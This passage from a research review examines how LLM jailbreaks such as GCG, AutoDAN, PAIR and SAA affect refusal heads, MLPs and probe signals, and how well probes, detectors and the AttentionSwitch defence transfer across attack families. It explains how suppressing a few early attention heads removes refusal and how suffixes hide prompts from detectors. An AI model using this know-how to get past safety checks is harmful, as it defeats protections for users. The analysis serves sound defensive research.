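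The attacks group differently by their effect on the layer 22 MLP in Llama-2 7B. ReNeLLM, DeepInception, CodeChameleon and GCG reduced the MLP's contribution to refusal, ReNeLLM most of all, but the MLP still promoted refusal under AutoDAN and GPTFuzz.

A refusal head can stay active while other heads weaken, so its activity does not show that the whole refusal signal is intact. He et al. chose the two heads using plain requests, so they could not have found a head that matters only for one attack. Their score also counts only a head's direct effect on the next word, so an early-layer head that is essential because it passes information to later heads could still score near zero.

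The scores are also correlational, because He and colleagues did not switch the heads off or restore them during an attack. They also don't say whether the averages exclude failed attempts. This could matter for PAIR, which succeeded on only 30% of requests to Llama-2 7B. If the average includes the 70% that failed, we would expect a strong refusal head.

#### Attacks that the model refuses at first

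Some of the differences arise because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. In one AutoDAN example on Llama-2 7B, the refusal head was strongly active while the model wrote an opening apology, then weakened before the harmful answer. In a DeepInception example, the head was never strongly active. A measurement taken before the first word would therefore miss much of AutoDAN's effect.

PAIR may sometimes work in the same way. He and colleagues decoded the activations of one PAIR prompt into words, layer by layer, and found that refusal words remained likely up to the last layer and no agreeable words appeared. For a GCG prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely words, but "Sure" dominated in the last few layers. In these examples, the model was therefore leaning towards agreement under GCG and ready to open with a refusal under PAIR, even though the two attacks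 have nearly identical head scores. This is some evidence that the high refusal signal Chua and colleagues found for PAIR reflects an opening refusal, but it comes from a single prompt on a different model.

The probes separate the attacks in a similar way. In the last ten or so layers of Llama-2 7B, they classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as harmless but AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful. In roughly the first ten layers, they classified most attacks as harmless, which He et al. consider the core mechanism that jailbreaks share. But the probes approached 99% accuracy only from around layer 10, so their classifications in earlier layers are weak evidence.

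He et al. also report that the probes scored prompts with larger shifts in the two heads as more harmless, with correlations from 0.64 in Vicuna 7B to 0.79 in Llama-2 7B. Some correlation was inevitable because they scored the heads with words taken from the probes' direction.

### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

The heads in *JailbreakScope* are in late layers, close to where the model chooses its words. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the earlier heads that help produce the refusal direction in the first place. They took this direction from layer 12 of Llama-3 8B and layer 14 of Llama-2 7B and traced it backwards. If a head applies the weights *W* to an input *x*, the contribution to a later direction *r* is

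$$(Wx)\cdot r = x\cdot(W^{\top}r)$$

so *Wᵀr* is the direction in the input that feeds into *r*. Repeating this step through the layers gives each head its own version of the refusal direction. The projection of the head's output onto that version measures how much the head contributes to refusal.

Yin and colleagues measured these contributions at the assistant-start position for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of those same requests. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 suitable pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

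To compare two kinds of prompt, they calculated how much a head's scores overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\left(p_1(z),\, p_2(z)\right)\,dz$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the distributions of the head's scores for the two kinds of prompt. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they share no scores. Yin and colleagues kept heads whose scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. They then used the same threshold to identify which of these heads changed under attack.

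| Heads that distinguish harmful from harmless requests | Llama-2 7B (480 heads analysed) | Llama-3 8B (416 heads analysed) |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly unchanged under attack | 43 | 80 |
| Suppressed | 20 | 21 |
| Strengthened | 19 | 17 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

#### Suppressing the heads directly

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues pushed those heads' outputs away from refusal while the models processed plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% on Llama-3 and 81.6% on Llama-2. Changing all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%. The same intervention on equal numbers of random heads produced rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Yin and colleagues do not report matching the random heads by layer, so part of the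 difference could come from intervening early in the model.

This is good evidence that suppressing a few early heads is enough to stop refusal, but, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that real attacks depend on suppressing them. To test that, they would have had to restore the heads during successful attacks and see whether the model refused.

#### Are they the same heads for every attack?

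Yin and colleagues combined all the attacks before classifying the heads and give no separate results for GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR or many-shot prompts. However, if an attack changes a head's scores in a share *f* of the prompts and leaves their distribution unchanged in the rest, the overlap must be at least 1 − *f*. A head could therefore fall below the 0.5 threshold only if its scores changed in more than half of the prompts.

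Successful attacks were rare, and one or two of the four methods may have supplied most of them. A head suppressed by only one method could therefore have qualified, which would not have happened if all four had contributed equally. The results are compatible with either a shared set of suppressed heads or a set that belongs mainly to the most successful attack. Sorting the existing data by attack would help considerably in determining which is correct.

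#### Do the strengthened heads still register harm?

Yin and colleagues argue that the strengthened heads help a representation of harm survive attacks. When they suppressed these heads during successful attacks, the average size of activations in middle-layer heads fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. The strengthened heads therefore contribute to later activity, but the average size of activations can't show whether that activity represents harm.

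In an analysis of individual tokens, suppressed and strengthened heads responded similarly to the words of the original harmful request. They differed in their response to the text the attack added, which typically lowered the suppressed heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about the same amount. The strengthened heads may therefore be responding more to the style of a jailbreak than to the harm in the request. Putting harmless requests into the same templates would distinguish between these explanations.

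Some information about harm does seem to survive the attacks. Yin and colleagues built a detector from a wider set of heads that distinguish plain harmful requests from harmless ones, and tested it on a version of HarmBench that includes GCG and AutoDAN attacks. The detector scored 0.916 out of 1 using Gemma 2B's activations, compared with 0.737 for the model's own refusals. With Llama-2 7B, it scored 0.797, slightly below the 0.832 for that model's refusals.

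#### Larger models and missing components

The same two kinds of head appeared in Llama-3 70B, with suppressed heads in the early layers and strengthened heads in later layers. But suppressing eight heads hardly affected the model's refusals, and Yin and colleagues had to suppress about 40 to raise the attack success rate to 97%. They identified the heads from only 40 successful attacks and tested the intervention on 50 requests. Refusal may be spread over more heads in larger models, but the evidence is limited.

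A more serious limitation is that Yin and colleagues left out the MLPs, whose nonlinear calculations make it hard to trace a direction backwards. Weng and colleagues found that later MLPs are largely responsible for turning recognition into refusal, so two attacks could suppress the same heads and still have different effects on later processing. Yin and colleagues also define every head's role by a single refusal direction, so their groups would miss any head that supports refusal through another direction.

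### Do attacks change the connections between components?

An attack might leave safety-related components active but change how they influence the rest of the model. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in Llama-2 7B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They used attribution graphs, which show how strongly each internal feature influences later ones for a given prompt. The features came from transcoders, small networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using only a few active features at a time. Their method covers the MLPs, which Yin and colleagues left out, but represents attention only indirectly.

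Wagle and colleagues compared 30 attack prompts with 30 harmless ones. Four of the attacks succeeded. For each pair, they took the 20 strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph and measured how much their strength changed in the attack prompt's graph. Attacks with larger changes were more likely to succeed (*r* = 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The number of suppressed features did not correlate with success. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route computation around safety features instead of suppressing them.

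The study's design does not support this conclusion well. The study compared the attacks with harmless questions rather than with plain harmful requests that the model had refused. A harmless question gives an attack little safety-related activity to suppress, and 23 of the 30 pairs showed no suppressed features. The prompts also differed in subject. One successful attack moved from cooking to chemistry and then to explosives, while one failed attack only told the model to ignore its training. The larger change in paths could reflect the change of topic.

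Wagle and colleagues also tried to reverse the four successful attacks by switching off the three features that had increased most in each, but this did not restore refusal in any of them. They suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features. They may also have chosen the wrong features, because the features that increase most don't necessarily have the largest effect.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

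*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* describes LOCA, a method that searches for a small set of changes to the model's activations that would make it refuse a particular jailbreak prompt. LOCA chooses which features to change by their estimated effect on the answer. The features are directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

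LOCA begins with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak of the same request that succeeds. It pairs their tokens, repeating or skipping tokens from the plain request until the lengths match. For each token *i* and direction *v*, it then estimates how much closer the jailbreak's first output token would come to that of the refusal if the activation matched the plain request along that direction:

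$$d(i,v) = \left[\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{plain}}\,\|\,p_{\text{jailbreak}}\right)\cdot v\right]\left[\left(h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i\right)\cdot v\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the model's two predictions are. The first bracket estimates how this distance changes as the jailbreak activation *hᵢ* moves along *v*, and the second is how far the activation must move to match the plain request. LOCA makes the change with the most negative value of *d*, recalculates all the estimates and repeats this up to 20 times.

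On Llama-3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore refusal, and the success rate reached 100% at layer 7. On Gemma-3 27B, the method needed about nine changes and worked well only from around layer 36. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Recalculating after each step and choosing a specific token for each change both improved the results. This may help explain why switching off three features at once achieved nothing in the attribution-graph study.

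These success rates depend only on whether the answer's first token matches that of the original refusal, so an answer like the one in He and colleagues' AutoDAN example could count as a refusal.

In one case study, an AutoDAN prompt led Llama to explain how to obtain firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests at an assistant-start token, and the other weakened a direction associated with harmless programming requests at a punctuation mark. This suggests that the attack suppressed a sign of harm and made the request look like ordinary coding work.

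At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes for the same prompt, most of which weakened directions associated with harmless text. The last change strengthened a direction that seemed to represent harmless questions, yet it led the model to refuse. That direction was probably mislabeled, so the verbal explanation is less reliable than the effect of the changes.

The paper's main analyses do not compare the sets of changes for different prompts, so they do not show whether two AutoDAN prompts share more changes than an AutoDAN prompt and a GCG prompt do. Comparing the sets directly could also be misleading, because the AutoDAN case has one explanation at layer 3 and another at layer 11, and LOCA does not guarantee that either is the only small set that works.

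A better test would apply the changes found for one prompt to other prompts at the same layer. If those changes restored refusal across AutoDAN prompts but not GCG or PAIR prompts, that would be good evidence of a mechanism specific to AutoDAN.

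## Do probes trained on some attack families work on others?

The unified view predicts that a probe trained on some attack families will also work on the others. In the largest test, probes predicted well whether attacks like those in their training data would succeed, but often did no better than guessing on new kinds of attack. This is some evidence for separate mechanisms, but probes can also fail on new prompts for reasons unrelated to how an attack works. Other detectors and defences, trained only on plain harmful requests, also work against many jailbreaks.

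### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and collected answers from five models. The methods included many-shot prompts, instructions to open the answer with an agreeable phrase, and leetspeak. They used HarmBench's automated grader to identify which attempts had succeeded.

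The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 methods with 300 prompts each would give only 10,500. It does not explain the difference, but in its plots one attack category contains 600 prompts, while every other category shown contains 300. The extra 300 may therefore come from a single method that supplied 600 prompts.

For each prompt, the main probes received one vector, the activation at the final prompt token averaged over all *L* layers:

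$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} x_{\text{final}}^{(l)}$$

The linear probe turns this vector into a probability of success:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma(w\cdot\bar{x} + b)$$

Here *w* and *b* are learned, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Kirch and colleagues also trained a small MLP and a small transformer, which can learn patterns that a single direction can't capture.

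These probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, not whether a request is harmful. Every prompt in the data contains a harmful request, so a perfect harm detector would give all of them the same label.

When the training data included every attack, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. Kirch and colleagues say they then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. But their plots show eleven categories, with percentages that are multiples of one eleventh, so they may have trained the probes on ten attacks at a time.

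The ranges below cover the three types of probe. The last two columns show how often the attacks worked.

| Model | Accuracy, known attacks | Mean accuracy, held-out attack | Held-out attacks above 80% accuracy | Median attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% | 2–4 of 11 | 4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% | 1–4 of 11 | 4% | 40% |
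| Llama-3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% | 3–4 of 11 | 2% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% | 5 of 11 | 26% | Over 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% | 0–1 of 11 | 10% | Over 60% |

Accuracy on a held-out attack was often below 50%, which Kirch and colleagues use as the chance level. The more flexible probes did not solve this problem, and all three types averaged between 57% and 61% across the five models.

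Probes transferred much better on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety fine-tuning. Perhaps attacks on such a model have less refusal training to overcome, so their success depends mostly on whether the model interprets the request correctly. But attacks also succeeded far more often on Ministral, so its probes had more successful attacks to train on.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks depend on distinct internal mechanisms, but they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that there may be universal features their probes could not find.

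#### Do the probes find causes?

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour, by shifting activations in a middle layer towards or away from what a probe associated with jailbreak success. They tested this on 100 plain harmful requests. With the MLP probe, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 21.0% to 41.0% in one direction and fell to 4.8% in the other. The linear probe had smaller effects, with rates of 27.8% and 15.2%.

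The probes evidently found features that can influence compliance. This does not show that different attacks use different features, because the test used plain requests and apparently relied on probes trained on all the attacks together. A more relevant experiment would use a probe trained on one attack to restore refusal, and check whether this stops that attack but leaves others working. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors transfer between attacks, which suggests that this might stop many of the others too.

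### Why a probe can fail on a new attack

Many of the attacks rarely worked, so there were few successes to train probes on. On Llama-3.2 3B, the most successful method worked on 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42, and the median method worked on about six. Even if all ten of the best methods had matched the most successful one, they would have supplied only about 420 successes. Because the activations have thousands of dimensions, many patterns could separate so few successes from the failures by chance.

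The attacks also succeeded at very different rates, which gives probes a shortcut. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, with equal numbers of prompts. A probe that only recognises the template, predicting success for the first attack and failure for the second, will be right 80% of the time. It will have learned nothing about why an individual attempt works, so there is no reason to expect it to work on a third template. Balancing successes and failures over the whole training set does not remove this shortcut. Researchers would have to balance them within each attack, or check whether the probe can tell successes from failures among prompts that use the same template.

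Every attack uses the same 300 requests. This should have made transfer easier, because a probe could learn which requests models tend to answer and apply that pattern to the held-out attack. The low scores suggest that this did not help much.

#### A misplaced threshold

A probe produces a score and predicts success when the score is above a chosen threshold. A new attack may shift all the scores up or down without changing their order. The probe then makes many mistakes at the old threshold, even though it still ranks successes above failures.

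Suppose a held-out attack succeeds 10 times in 100 attempts. The probe scores the successes from 0.2 to 0.4 and the failures from 0 to 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels every attempt a failure, so it gets all 90 failures right and all 10 successes wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing. Yet every success scores higher than every failure, and a threshold of 0.15 would classify all 100 attempts correctly.

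A measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the threshold and asks only about the order of the scores:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{success}} > s_{\text{failure}}\right)$$

It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means a random one. The table adds an invented case in which the scores shift upwards instead.

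| Scores of the 10 successes | Scores of the 90 failures | Accuracy at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0–0.1 | 90% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.6–0.7 | 10% | 50% | 1 |

Ordinary accuracy can thus be far below 50% even when the probe ranks the attempts perfectly.

Something like the upward shift seems to have happened on Llama-3.2 3B. For most attacks, the held-out set apparently includes all 300 prompts, with successes at their natural rate. Since no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time, a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The actual probes averaged 55% to 64% accuracy. Missed successes can account for at most 14 percentage points of the errors, so the probes must have wrongly predicted success for at least 22% of the prompts. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures makes this kind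 of error likely. AUROC for each held-out attack would help show how much of the failure is not due to the choice of threshold.

### Harmfulness probes can fail without a jailbreak

Most probes in safety research are trained to recognise harmful requests, not to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such probes transfer between ordinary sets of harmful requests, using seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a simple classifier on the last layer's activation at the last token. It was trained to distinguish one set of harmful requests from the harmless instructions in Alpaca.

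The figures below are the share of prompts that the probes classified correctly. Dolly contains harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones.

| Harmful training set | New prompts from the training sets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

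The probes missed most of the harmful requests in both new sets, even though the requests were undisguised. If a probe can fail this badly on plain requests, its failure on a jailbreak is weak evidence that the jailbreak uses a new mechanism.

A misplaced threshold may explain some of these results, but not all of them, because each test set contains only one kind of prompt and the results are simple accuracies. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench requests. The Gemma-3 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, for example, flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests. A lower threshold would catch more harmful requests, but harmless prompts would still have the highest scores.

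The probes had probably learned to detect whether a request was phrased as a question or an instruction. The two harmful training sets are mostly questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions. A probe could therefore do very well in training by separating the two forms, but it would then tend to classify HarmBench and AdvBench prompts as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless but keep the surrounding wording, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words in innocent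 contexts.

These tests show what the probes used, not everything the models represent. Alpaca contains few harmless requests that look like the harmful ones, so a probe could do well in training without distinguishing harm from phrasing. The activations may have contained a good harmfulness signal that the probe did not need to use.

Prompt length can also affect how well a probe works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing kinds of probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and a new design helped. Kramár and colleagues used known jailbreaks only for testing, not for training, and they say their work does not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks. Role-play prompts can run to hundreds of tokens, so a probe trained on short requests might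 miss them mainly because of their length.

### Detecting twelve families without training on any

Whether a detector trained only on plain requests catches jailbreaks depends heavily on the attack, the detector and the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, compared several detectors on twelve jailbreak families and four models. The detectors had to distinguish attack prompts from harmless ones, whether or not the attacks succeeded.

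One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 plain harmful requests and 800 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts included 200 that look harmful, which helps guard against the shortcuts Wang and colleagues found. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so all twelve families were held out.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector would flag about 1% or 5% of harmless prompts from real users. The results below are averages over the twelve families, except for the last two columns, which cover SAA, an attack that combines a written template with an optimised suffix.

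| Model | Average AUROC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms | SAA: AUROC | SAA: detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 0.882 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 0.586 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% | 0.968 | 46.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% | 0.885 | 0% |

Much of what the probe learned from plain requests carried over to jailbreaks, since it usually ranked them above harmless prompts. But it missed many attacks at thresholds practical for a real service. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, it ranked SAA prompts fairly well but detected almost none of them at those thresholds. On Llama-3, its ranking of them was only slightly better than chance, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

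The choice of harmless prompts also affects how well a probe appears to transfer. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the 5% threshold using Dolly, the linear probe detected 95.4% of attacks on Llama-2 instead of 70.5%, but it also flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Two studies that chose different harmless prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same probe.

#### Results by family

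MTK is the detector with the most detailed results. It compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 plain harmful reference prompts. It flags prompts whose pattern across the layers is unusual for harmless text. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each family that MTK detected with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| Family | Type of attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
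|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Template with optimised suffix | 11.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 2.6 |
| nanoGCG | Optimised suffix | 42.9 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Zulu | Translation | 3.4 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | Optimised template | 93.6 | 95.6 | 10.8 | 74.4 |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 58.4 | 86.2 | 12.4 | 78.8 |
| IJP | Jailbreaks collected from users | 96.3 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 72.5 |
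| JailJudge | Mixed benchmark prompts | 54.8 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| PAIR | Semantic rewriting | 76.8 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 72.6 |
| TAP | Semantic rewriting | 80.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| PAP, written by GPT-3.5 | Persuasion | 73.7 | 68.4 | 36.8 | 52.6 |
| PAP, written by GPT-4 | Persuasion | 68.2 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 47.7 |
| PAP, written by Llama-2 | Persuasion | 24.3 | 40.5 | 32.4 | 27.0 |

MTK's AUROC was at least 0.84 for every family on every model, yet its detection rates ranged from almost zero to 100%. The SAA result on Llama-2 is much like the invented example. Lowering the threshold slightly raised false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%. Someone who saw only the result at the stricter threshold might conclude that SAA leaves no trace the detector can find.

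Some differences between families are real, but others are fragile. On Llama-3, MTK consistently missed SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues confirmed this with 850 different requests. MTK detected 0.7% of them with the suffix and 96.9% without it, so the suffix hid the prompts from this detector. The perfect score for SAA on Mistral is much less reliable. Across 50 random seeds, which changed the reference prompts among other things, detection of SAA on that model ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. Some of the families are also small, including the three persuasion sets, which contain 19, 44 and 37 prompts.

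PAIR is one of the families that MTK detects most consistently, even though Chua and colleagues found a negative harmfulness signal for it on Llama-3.1 8B. MTK measures how unusual a prompt's activations are, not how harmful they look, so a PAIR prompt could score low on harmfulness and still stand out from what real users usually write.

A detector can miss a signal that is present in the model. On Llama-2, the linear probe detected 0.2% of SAA prompts, while GradSafe detected 81.2%. GradSafe compares gradients (how the model's parameters would change in training) instead of activations. A simple filter for improbable text, which does not use the model's internal activity, detected all of the SAA prompts.

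#### Adding one family to the reference prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK after replacing 200 of its harmful reference prompts with prompts that resemble attacks from one family, SAA, and resetting the threshold. None of the replacement prompts appeared in the test. The figures are averages over three sets of reference prompts.

| Model | SAA detected, before → after | Other eleven families detected, before → after |
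|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

On three models, the new examples made SAA much easier to detect and the other families slightly harder. On Mistral, they made every family harder to detect. If every family produced the same strong signature, examples of one should help detect the others.

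But the detector may have learned the format of SAA prompts rather than how they work. Shuffled and random variants of the new examples also raised detection of SAA to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so an attack's format seems to be enough to improve its detection.

The study also raises a question about Kirch and colleagues' labels. Of 40 answers that the HarmBench grader had marked as harmful, Tehabsim and colleagues found that only 3 met a stricter standard of practically useful harm. Kirch and colleagues report high agreement between the same grader and human judgements, so the difference may lie in how strict the standard is. The standard matters for transfer because the answers labelled as successes may be fully usable under one attack but vague under another. A probe trained on the first attack might then fail on the second even if both weaken refusal in the same way.

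### A defence trained on plain requests

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from a defence. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, strengthen or weaken the outputs of about 20% of a model's attention heads while it reads the prompt. For each selected head, the defence multiplies the output *o* by a positive number *α*:

$$\hat{o} = \alpha\,o, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left[\lambda\, g\left(\frac{q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right]$$

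Here *q* is the head's query, the vector that determines which tokens it attends to, and *d* is the number of dimensions in *q*. The defence learns *w* and *b*, the function *g* keeps the result between −1 and 1, and *λ* limits how far the output can change. The expression inside *g* has the same form as a linear probe, so each selected head effectively has a small probe that uses its query to set how strongly the head acts. This probe is trained on whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, rather than on labelled activations as an ordinary probe would be.

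In one experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. Across five models and nine kinds of test, it rejected an average of 96.44% of harmful prompts, compared with about 71% for the undefended models. The nine kinds of test include plain requests and six closely related methods that optimise tokens, so they cover fewer than nine distinct attack families.

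The table gives average rejection rates over the five models after training on different kinds of harmful prompt.

| Test prompts | No defence | Trained on plain requests | Trained on human-written jailbreaks | Trained on GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| Six token-optimisation attacks | 74.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 98.3% |
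| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| All nine | 71.2% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Training on any one kind of prompt protected the models against all the others. Training on plain requests alone helped most against PAIR, where rejection almost doubled. Each kind of jailbreak was somewhat easier to stop when the training included that kind, but the differences were small.

The models still answered most harmless prompts with the defence in place. After training on plain requests, they gave helpful answers to 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 99.1% before. They wrongly refused 10.3% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 8.6% before. None of these prompts came in the form of a jailbreak, so the models might still have refused a harmless request inside a role-play template.

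The defence seems to depend on information from the prompt. When Obidov and colleagues replaced the adjustable factors with fixed ones in a version trained on all three kinds of harmful prompt, average rejection fell from 96.6% to 82.9%. This suggests that information useful for deciding when to refuse survives many different attacks.

As with subtracting a jailbreak vector, this result does not show that the attacks failed to trigger refusal for the same reason. The optimised suffixes may also have been easy to disrupt because the search had tuned them to the original model. When attackers could optimise GCG and PAIR prompts against the defended models, the average rejection rate was 85.2%. The result for human-written jailbreaks is harder to explain by such tuning, because nobody tuned them to a particular model's activations.

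### Successful transfer can also mislead

A probe may transfer because jailbreaks look alike as text. Many are long, contain explicit instructions about how to answer, or set up an unusual scenario. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreak and harmless prompts form separate groups in the activations of a range of models, including base models without safety training and a version of Llama-3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. The base and modified models have little or no refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to defeat, so much of the separation must come from other properties of the prompts.

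A probe trained on plain harmful requests may also work on jailbreaks because the model's activations still contain information about the harm. If the probe detects both a GCG prompt and a role-play prompt, neither attack has completely removed that information. The attacks must then defeat refusal in some other way, but the probe cannot show whether both use the same method.

Probes that predict whether an attack succeeds face a different problem, because they may detect the model's decision to comply after the attack has worked. Kirch and colleagues found that the accuracy of single-layer probes tended to rise slightly with depth, which is consistent with later layers representing that decision more clearly. If probes do detect the decision, one trained on ciphers could predict which suffixes succeed even if the two attacks work differently, with ciphers keeping the harm signal from forming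 and suffixes leaving it intact but blocking refusal.

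## Does the same attack work the same way in different models?

Many attacks work on more than one model, but the prompts that succeed can differ considerably, even between models with the same training data and safety training. An internal signature belongs to an attack family only if it recurs across models, so some of the differences found between families may reflect the models as much as the attacks. For example, Chua and colleagues found that PAIR produced different readings on Llama and Qwen, and Kirch and colleagues' probes transferred much better on Ministral 8B than on four other models.

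### Identical training, different weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation comes from chance in training. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes three one-billion-parameter pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing the pretraining text). The three runs for each recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the text.

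Chang and colleagues made two versions of each of the 75 base models, using the same safety post-training but changing the order of the examples. They then gave each of the 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers to each prompt. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals, and its vulnerability profile lists its vulnerability to every prompt.

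They compared models by correlating their profiles. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for sampling noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here *r_ab* is the raw correlation between models *a* and *b*, and each *ρ* measures how consistent a model's profile is between two halves of its answers. For one pair, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

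| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run accounted for most of the drop, and also changing the data added little. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also found the gap between the first two rows in smaller models and with different safety data.

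Models pretrained with the same seed still had different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844 on average. The seed does not control tiny numerical differences between GPU computations, and these are apparently enough to change the result of training.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run of the same recipe. Some of this agreement arises because certain jailbreak templates are strong and certain requests are easy to get answered in any model. Which template works with which request, however, depends heavily on the run. When Chang and colleagues removed the effects of template strength and request difficulty from 1,212 prompts built from 91 templates, the gap between same-run and different-run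 pairs rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

Attack rankings were also unstable. The same template was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model 2.2% of the time within a run and 25.3% of the time between runs.

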